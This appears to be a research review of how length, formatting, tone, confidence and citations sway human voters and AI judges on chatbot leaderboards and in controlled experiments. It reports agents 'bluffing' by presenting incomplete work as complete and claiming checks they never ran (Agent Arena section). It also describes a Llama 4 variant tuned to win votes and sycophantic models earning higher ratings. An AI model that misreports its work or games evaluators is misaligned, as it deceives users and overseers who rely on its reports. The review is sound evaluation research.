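| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, but none of these changes was statistically decisive. On the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the effect of the formatting adjustment ran from −0.079 to +0.054, so the true effect could be a modest loss of agreement or a slightly smaller gain. The seven results also aren't independent evidence against style control, since many of the same models appear in several of them.

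The test also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved furthest on the live site, because they have no matching entry in the Epoch index. The index gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 155 points and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 140, but the live French ranking put Flash ahead of Pro both before the adjustment (5th versus 15th) and after it (12th versus 27th).

Voters may be reacting to bold text and headings regardless of what the answer contains, in which case adjusting for formatting removes a bias. But better models may also organize their answers better, and the adjustment would then remove part of their real advantage. Agreement with benchmarks should rise after the adjustment under the first explanation and fall under the second, but the intervals are too wide to exclude either.

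A ranking based on user votes can agree with benchmarks even if voters ignore what the answers say. Suppose voters looked only at headings, and stronger models happened to use more of them. The ranking would agree fairly well with benchmarks, and removing the effect of headings would spoil that agreement. Even a clear fall in agreement after this correction therefore wouldn't show that voters had judged the content well. The original agreement would also last only until weaker models learned to use headings too.

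Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and style-adjusted rankings side by side. Readers can then see how much a model's rank changes with the adjustment, without being told that either ranking is correct.

### Arena's own results

Arena users had asked why OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. Li and colleagues addressed this in August 2024 with Arena's first adjusted ranking, which controlled for length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

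Two "mini" models fell and the largest Llama rose. This is reassuring, but like GPT-5.3's jump in France, it shows only that the new order matched what people already believed.

Li and colleagues called length the dominant style factor and the formatting effects second-order. The French results disagree with this less than they seem to, even though they put bold text ahead of length. When Zilinskas and colleagues added only length to the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient in their data as well. Its coefficient shrank after they added the language measures, one of which falls automatically as a text gets longer. The two studies also scale their differences differently, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable.

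For its 2025 analysis of emoji and tone, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of the answers in each conversation into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Positive tone was still strongly associated with winning when the analysts left formatting out.

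Tone is hard to separate from substance when it is part of what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who type prompts like "Roast me", which a polite paragraph fails to answer. To a lesser degree, a cheerful tone may also be part of what a user wants in reply to a cheerful message. Arena describes the analysis as observational and warns that positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

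### Long answers and irrelevant citations

SEAL Showdown, an arena run by the data company Scale AI, interrupts people using a chat application and asks them to compare their current model's next answer with one from an unnamed rival. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th among the 13 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Both tend to write long answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved into first. About 89% of the users had a college degree and all had verified accounts, so the preference for long answers is not limited to anonymous users.

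Style aside, a gain in capability can win votes only if people make requests that require it. In Scale AI's data, most requests needed no more than high-school or undergraduate knowledge, and the hard requests on which extended reasoning helped were too rare to affect the ranking much.

Answers that cite sources give the clearest sign that appearance can attract votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web before answering. Answers with more citations won more often. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers split the answers from about 800 conversations into single claims. An AI system then read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

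In the regression, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded links almost regardless of whether they supported the claim. An irrelevant citation doesn't make an answer easier to use, so usability is a poor explanation for this result, and persuasion becomes more likely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because answers with many claims can have many citations of both kinds, some "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, and Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational.

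The same project produced some of the better evidence that voters respond to substance. Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena twice, once with web search and once without, and hid the citations so that they couldn't influence voters. Over 544 comparisons, voters preferred the two versions about equally. On requests to look up a fact, though, they significantly preferred the version that could search (p = 0.012). The most likely reason is that its answers contained more precise facts, which voters noticed even if they didn't check them.

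When voters compared the same model with and without search on requests to edit or process a text, they leaned towards the version without search (p = 0.077). Miroyan and colleagues noticed that this version often used more lists and headings on such requests, so even comparing a model with itself doesn't hold presentation constant.

### How far individual users disagree

All these analyses average over many people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well the average fits individual users. From an early set of Arena data, they took the 115 users with at least 25 votes, ranked the 20 models separately for each user and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was close to zero (0.04) with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts scores after each result. They conclude that the overall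 leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. These users submitted 59 different requests on average, which gives each of the 20 models about six comparisons per user. A model that a user would prefer 60% of the time in the long run has a 46% chance of winning at most three of six. So two people with the same taste would often end up with quite different rankings.

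The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 supports the same conclusion, because both figures come from the same votes. Elo changes a rating by a limited amount after each comparison, so a few results can't move it far. The plain Bradley–Terry method finds the strength that best fits the results, which is infinite for a model that has won all three of its comparisons. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away. With so few votes, Bradley–Terry probably picks up a lot of noise as well. Ranking the models twice for each user, from separate halves of the user's votes, would show how much noise there is.

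Vote records give some evidence of real differences between users. A program given each user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than assuming the average, and Bradley–Terry ratings with 12% less. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the program's design, which tends to overstate the improvement.

Some disagreement between users is surely real and need not concern style. A person who mostly asks about history and one who mostly asks for code are testing different capabilities, so their rankings could differ even if neither cared about formatting.

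### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and promoted it with the score of a version adapted to voters. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Arena was then called. That score put the version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

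The version on Arena's leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one that people could download. In an April 8 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had not been open enough about this version being tuned to win people's votes. Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking, and said it was updating its policies to prevent further confusion.

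The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that, in the published comparisons, the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with many emoticons. The downloadable version lacked this style. It entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025) reported that by April 11 it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months old. In Scale AI's arena, which used a released version, it ranked last of 13 models in September and 12th after style control.

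Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model correctly.

The 30-place gap may not be due only to emoji and headings, because the two versions were tuned separately and their answers may have differed in content as well as style. Arena's tone analysis partly supports the view that style contributed, since the experimental Maverick was one of the models that fell when the regression controlled for emoji, sentiment and formatting. The episode does show that a company can tune a model to win votes, and that the resulting rank may not apply to the model people get.

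Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. They argued that companies could enter many versions, publish the best score and drop the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard went from 23.5% to 49.9%.

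Arena's *Our response* disputed most of this. It pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about live votes. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It also said that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". Arena did promise that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

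The 11 points measure luck. The best of 50 noisy scores is usually a little too high, and fresh votes correct that. But testing many variants also reveals which style voters like. If voters prefer a variant because it is chattier, its lead reflects a real preference, and more votes will confirm it. The experimental Maverick was probably a substantial improvement at pleasing voters, but its score could not show whether it was better at anything else.

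### Do voters reward looks over truth?

Surge AI, which sells evaluation work and so competes with Arena for customers, makes the harshest version of the charge. It claims in a blog post that Arena's users skim for two seconds and pick the answer that looks more impressive. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, as the losing answer explained.

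Such votes clearly occur, but the 52% is harder to believe as a general figure. If voters tossed a coin, a careful grader would disagree with about half of their choices, so 52% would mean that voters do no better than chance. Rankings built from coin tosses would not correlate at 0.7 with capability benchmarks, but the raw French ranking did. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 comparisons from their search arena, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is not much lower than the 71% agreement between experts in OpenAI's GDPval test. The sample is small, though, and experts can like headings too, so their agreement with users doesn't show that the preferred answers were correct.

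Goedecke argues that anyone could see GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but that beyond that level, people struggle to tell which of two good answers is better. He once asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and got two long, detailed answers that emphasized different points. He couldn't tell which emphasis was right. A voter in that position has little to judge except style. If Goedecke is correct, presentation should influence votes more as models improve, because differences in substance become harder to see.

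The French data allow a rough check of Goedecke's argument, with mixed results. One standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in matchups between low-rated models and 13.5% higher odds between top-rated models, the opposite of what the argument implies. Headings had a slightly stronger association with winning at the top than at the bottom (13.7% against 10.5%), while the association for lists turned negative. The ratings that define these groups come from the same votes, so the comparison is weak evidence.

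Goedecke also distinguishes judging an answer from using it. A person choosing between two replies may be swayed by a friendly tone, but someone with a program to fix will stay with the model that fixes it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly claims that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users instead of performance in long, consequential tasks. It bases this claim on the findings about private testing and unequal access to data, but those findings concern what companies did and are not evidence of what persuades voters.

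### Arena's later measures

Arena replies to its critics that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. It thinks the real danger is that a stylish answer can hide errors, so in July 2026 it began to measure errors directly. AI agents with web search checked more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison. Users can switch on a ranking that weights these results at 25% and votes at 75%.

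About 87% of the claims in the text arena were true. Across models, the preference score and the factual score had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Anthropic's models generally scored better on preference, while OpenAI's newest models scored better on facts. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply as the weight on facts increased.

This supports the critics on an important point, since a high rank in the votes is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right. But it doesn't show that voters prefer false answers. The factual score ignores whether an answer is useful, so a model can do well by making few claims or safe ones. An answer with no checkable claims even ties with an accurate one. A more detailed explanation has more chances to be wrong, and voters may reasonably prefer it despite an occasional mistake.

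For longer jobs, Arena has moved away from pairwise votes altogether. Arena's Agent Arena gives each user's session a randomly chosen model that can run programs and create files. In its original form, it combined five measurements:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the model carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction;
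- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in these results to the model rather than to the kind of people who chose it. The last two measurements come from the computer's responses, so an attractive layout can't improve them. The other three still depend on the user's reaction. A user who has run the finished program has much better grounds for approval than someone comparing two paragraphs, but users don't have to run it before they click.

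Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a bluff fooled the user, the user's button press would count as a success. In October 2026 Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which its *Product Changelog* describes as measuring unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and Arena reports that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they had not run.

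## Experiments on human readers

Experiments can test the effect of presentation more directly than vote records can, by asking people to judge the same answer in different forms. If only the presentation differs, any change in judged quality must come from that difference. This condition is hard to meet because most of these studies have a language model write the versions, and a model that makes an answer longer or more confident often also adds or strengthens claims.

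### Attorneys and longer drafts

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well specialists recognize better work. The participants were 51 practicing attorneys with a median of ten years' experience, and the 30 tasks were typical of large US law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every document. For each task, the researchers asked it for "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions, specifying that level for each of six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. The attorneys compared two versions at a time and could not call a tie. They chose the version meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

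This result may reflect a modest ability to spot good legal work, but the attorneys may also have been rewarding length. The version meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent versions were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The attorneys were not choosing by length alone, since that would have given them a score of 99.3%.

In a follow-up, twelve of the attorneys returned to judge pairs they had seen before. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the intermediate one. The old version had been shorter than the excellent document, and the new one was longer by about the same number of words. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the old intermediate one had 1,000, the new one had about 3,000. Across 300 matched judgments, the share preferring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The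 95% interval for the drop is 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points.

If length had no effect and the new version differed only in length, the share would have stayed at 70.3%. If length were the only thing that mattered, the share would have fallen to 29.7%. The actual figure is about two-thirds of the way from 70.3% to 29.7%.

Yang and colleagues express this with two equations, in percentage points. L is what the excellent document gains from being longer, and Q is what it gains from everything else:

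$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. The original preference for the excellent documents was 20.3 points above an even split, and length is associated with 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. For two documents of equal length, the model predicts that 57.0% of attorneys would prefer the excellent one.

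These estimates are imprecise. The interval for L is 5.7 to 20.5 points and the interval for Q is 0.7 to 13.2, so length's share of the lead could be from 44% to 94%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation ignores similarities between judgments on the same task.

The other problem is that the new versions may differ in more than length, which more data would not fix. Claude was still told to write at the lower level, but 3,000 words have room for exceptions and side issues that don't fit into 1,000. Suppose 10 points of the preference for the new version came from the merit of this extra analysis. The length effect would then be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, and other qualities would account for 12.0. If Claude instead padded the text to reach the word count, the new versions were worse than the old ones, and the true length effect is larger than 13.3 points.

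Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have altered quality, and they did not check whether the longer versions were more accurate. The follow-up therefore changed length without holding correctness fixed. It shows that asking Claude to write more was enough to cancel the advantage of asking it to write excellently, but not whether the attorneys were wrong to be impressed.

### Rubrics and preferences

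JudgmentBench mainly compares two ways of grading. On alternate tasks, the attorneys scored each document separately with a rubric, an expert-written list of points to award or deduct. The version intended to be better got the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of pairs. Each score took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a pairwise choice. When the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task to rank the three levels, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics.

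The length result makes the advantage of preferences over rubrics much less convincing. The study measures success by the intended order, which nearly matches the order of length, so a method influenced by length will look more accurate. The predicted 57.0% for documents of equal length is only 2.8 points above the rubrics' 54.2%. This comparison is rough, because the 57.0% comes from twelve attorneys and only from pairs with an excellent document, and nobody scored the new versions with rubrics.

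Pooling the attorneys' judgments doesn't remove the problem either. It averages out individual preferences, but a preference that most of them share becomes clearer as judgments are added. A slight shared preference for long documents could therefore produce a nearly perfect ranking of the three levels.

The rubrics also had weaknesses. Two documents from different levels earned the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics were evidently less sensitive to length than the attorneys' preferences were, but they may also have been less sensitive to quality. Their practical advantage is that a reader can see which points produced the score. Yang and colleagues suggest that preferences may be quicker partly because attorneys used shortcuts, such as favoring the longer document.

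### Long answers with errors

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about quality by planting errors in the answers. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* (not the similarly titled 2026 paper about AI reviewers). They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words, with or without factual errors, and corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow these instructions. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts or bad advice. The judges were 377 crowd workers, plus 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom the paper calls experts and who judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

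| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowd workers by 121 points, but filling it with major errors lowered the rating by only 66. The errors were obvious, with one answer recommending ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The ratings imply that a crowd worker would pick the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time.

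The experts reversed that order and would pick the short correct answer about 69% of the time. But they still rated a long answer with one minor error above the short correct one. Some expert ratings are based on as few as 28 comparisons, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

The researchers controlled both length and errors, so this design allows a comparison of their effects. But it doesn't separate the effect of length as presentation from the effect of content. A 50-word answer about stress offers fewer suggestions than a 100-word one, and someone who wants ideas may reasonably rate it lower.

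Length might also affect whether readers notice a mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals 15 AI-written solutions to reasoning questions, seven of which reached a wrong conclusion. Readers caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length solutions, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But the intervals are wide (36 to 71% for the medium group), and each question came with only one solution, so each length group contained just a few flawed solutions. The errors in the medium group may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length.

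### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or in a cautious and uncertain way, and asked crowd workers to flag factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a subset of about 300 examples themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

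| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The study did not hold correctness constant. By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers also supplied the reference grades used to test their own hypothesis, and they concede that these grades aren't strictly unbiased.

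Even so, the pattern is hard to explain without an effect of tone. More of the assertive answers were wrong, so the crowd workers would have flagged more of them if they had missed the same share of errors regardless of tone, but they flagged fewer.

The workers' general impressions also influenced their verdicts on facts. Some answers responded to a different question, and the workers marked these as less factual even though they had been instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

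A much larger experiment, run in June 2025, varied confidence and correctness separately. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They randomly assigned whether the answer was correct and varied what accompanied it, including signals of high or low confidence, source icons or nothing. Each incorrect answer contained one of three errors: advice to water a snake plant every day, multiplication instead of division, or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

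Among participants who saw a confidence signal, correct answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62. Answers with a high-confidence signal also averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62, so the signal affected perceived accuracy about as much as correctness did. Warren and colleagues found no evidence that the signal's effect differed between correct and incorrect answers, so a high-confidence signal made false information more believable too.

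The confidence signals and correctness both had small effects, about a sixth of a standard deviation each. Few people know the right dose of labetalol, and participants saw only one answer, so errors were hard to spot. An arena voter who sees doses of 100 mg and 500 mg side by side at least learns that one must be wrong. The experiment also used only three questions, with one wrong answer to each, and most of its confidence signals were labels beneath the answer rather than the tone of the answer.

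### Longer explanations persuade without informing

A study must measure whether readers know more afterwards to tell persuasion from usability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) came close to measuring this by asking 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a quiz or exam question was correct.

For 179 of them, the explanation varied while the answer stayed the same. It could be a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation or a long one. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each length came in three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

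Participants trusted confident explanations more than hesitant ones, and long explanations more than short ones. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a participant gave a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

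This is the clearest evidence among these studies that style can persuade readers rather than make answers more useful to them, since readers became more confident but no better informed. All nine styles presented the same answer, so its correctness did not vary, although the reasoning given for it did. The result may not hold for people who know the subject and can follow the argument. The models were also fairly weak, answering only 50 to 63% of the selected questions correctly, so many of the explanations supported a wrong answer.

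A model's expressed confidence can be informative if it follows the model's own uncertainty. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing all expressed confidence from a comparison would therefore remove useful information along with the unwarranted confidence.

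A model's answer can also make readers more accurate and still leave them too confident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a study with 1,364 participants. Those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence raised their accuracy from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose about twice as much, from 69% to 85%. Because they saw a new answer as well as a confidence figure, the result doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

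### Rewriting that removes doubt

Models often make wording more confident without being told to. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used an AI judge to compare the certainty of each version with that of the original. Expressed certainty changed in 30 to 49% of outputs on average, depending on the model. For scientific findings rewritten as news, the figure reached 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

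Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Asking models to preserve the original certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

In this study, 129 people decided which of two texts sounded more certain, and their answers were used to validate the AI judge. They agreed only weakly with one another, and the judge matched their consensus better than the average participant did. The study did not measure whether people trusted the more certain-sounding text more.

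Correctness was not held constant either. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation, which could be false even if the original was true. Researchers who ask a model to change only the tone of an answer therefore need to check that it hasn't changed the content.

### Citations, agreement and author labels

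Search Arena's voters favored answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, but those votes couldn't show whether the links caused the preference. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by assigning links at random. Its 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were either relevant search results or links from other participants' questions.

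Participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations, even when the links were random, although relevant links earned more trust. Five citations raised ratings no more than one did. The effect was small, with the number of citations explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

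The design still controls well for correctness. The website added the links after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not improve the text, and random assignment should make the answers about equally accurate across groups. Any trust that readers gained from the random links must therefore come from persuasion.

An answer can also please readers by taking their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed what users already believed, with one that did not. In one study with hypothetical conversations and another with live ones, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher.

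Users may rate a model lower when it challenges them. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" persona lower on respect than an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Participants' odds of becoming less confident were also about five times as high with the objective persona as with the ordinary one, although the interval runs from 1.9 to 13.6 and the overall test for such differences was inconclusive.

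Neither result isolates the effect of presentation, because an answer that agrees with the user makes different claims from one that disagrees. Sometimes the user is right, and agreeing is the better answer. To show that people rate agreement more highly than it deserves, a study would need to use questions with known answers and vary whether the user starts out right or wrong.

Showing readers the same answer under different author labels would be a cleaner test of framing, because the text itself doesn't change. Such an experiment could test conflicting theories that Ding and colleagues describe. People may trust human sources more, or they may trust a machine more because it seems impartial. Arena and GDPval hide the names to keep such effects out of their scores, which works as long as readers can't identify the author from the answer's style.

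### Expertise, time and checking

Wu and Aji's ratings suggest that expertise helps readers catch large errors, but its effect on the preference for length is less clear. In JudgmentBench, attorneys with up to seven years' experience chose the intended version about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more chose it 56% of the time. The intended version was nearly always longer, so senior attorneys may have been less impressed by length. They may also have cared less about the qualities the researchers built in. Separate length-reversal results for junior and senior attorneys could help distinguish these explanations.

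People without subject knowledge mostly follow the model. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants for their own answer after showing them the model's. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Slower judgments aren't reliably better. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people judged whether claims were true, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall (0.10). Among people whose only aid was a model's explanation, longer times were associated with lower accuracy (−0.54). In JudgmentBench, the slower half of the evaluations favored the intended version slightly more often than the faster half (71% against 65%). Neither study assigned time at random, and people may take longer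 over questions they find difficult, so these figures don't show how extra time would affect the same person's judgment on the same question.

Letting people check facts doesn't help if they don't do it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors. Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants hovered over citations to see where they led, and participants did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When participants did inspect random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

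People may sincerely describe themselves as more careful than the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment were. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The two findings are compatible, since 42% of the participants who saw citations in the experiment checked at least one.

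Asking for a separate accuracy score doesn't solve the problem by itself. Wu and Aji had crowd workers score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and found no significant improvement in their judgments. Evidence can also leave people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, participants who had explanations or retrieved evidence reported average confidence above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale even when they were wrong.

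Warren and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference reliable checking could make. After participants gave their first ratings, the researchers told them whether the chatbot had been right. Trust in correct and incorrect answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation before this feedback and by almost two standard deviations after it. Once participants had the feedback, the type of confidence or source signal no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

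## Experiments on AI judges and reward models

Developers now use AI judges and reward models for much of the grading that people used to do. These graders are easier to test than people because researchers can show them a dozen versions of the same answer without the fatigue that would affect a person. But language models write most of the altered versions here too, so the content may change along with the presentation.

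### Running and testing a judge

Anyone setting up an AI judge has to write an instruction, choose an order for the two answers and define a scale. The instruction may name criteria such as accuracy or clarity, and it may require the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Order matters because some models favor whichever answer comes first or last. The scale may offer only A, B or a tie, or it may include degrees of preference, as Arena-Hard-Auto's five-point scale does. A reward model normally needs none of this, because it scores each answer separately.

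One way to find out what a judge responds to is to rewrite all of a model's answers, say in a sarcastic tone, and see how far its win rate against an unchanged opponent falls. Another is to show the judge both versions of the same answer. If they contain the same information, an unbiased judge should call a tie or pick each about equally often. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, summarizes such results with a bias score:

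$$b = P(\text{prefers the version with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the version without it})$$

A judge that picks the bulleted version in 80 of 100 pairs, the plain one in 10 and a tie in 10 scores 0.7.

### The 2024 experiment

Feuer and colleagues applied the rewriting method to Arena-Hard-Auto in 2024. They took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3 8B, and made four altered sets. For three of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was told to rewrite every answer but keep all factual claims. One set was to be as repetitive as possible, one as short as possible, and one obnoxious and sarcastic. For the fourth, the researchers themselves changed one salient fact in each answer, for example by writing that something never happens instead of always. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, because the test's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, cost more.

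| Change to the answers | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These losses are relative, so a model with a 40% win rate would drop to about 35% with the wrong facts, 15% with the short answers and below 2% with the sarcastic ones.

The four changes differ in size, though. The factual error altered one statement, while shortening and sarcasm affected the whole text. Extreme shortening can remove explanations that a reader would want, and many people would mark down an obnoxious answer. The figures show that this judge gave answers with a salient error most of their usual credit, but without human grades for the same four sets, they can't show how far the judge's priorities were from a reader's.

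The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini missed the errors or detected them but gave them little weight. The first problem calls for giving the judge a correct answer to compare with, and the second for changing its instructions.

In a separate test, judges rated five criteria as well as overall quality. Feuer and colleagues measured how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score across models and averaged the results for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

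| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers conclude that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. But the same judge rated both style and overall quality, so it may have rated an answer's style highly because it liked the answer overall. Correctness also correlated highly with the overall ratings, and correlations across whole models can't show which criterion decided individual verdicts.

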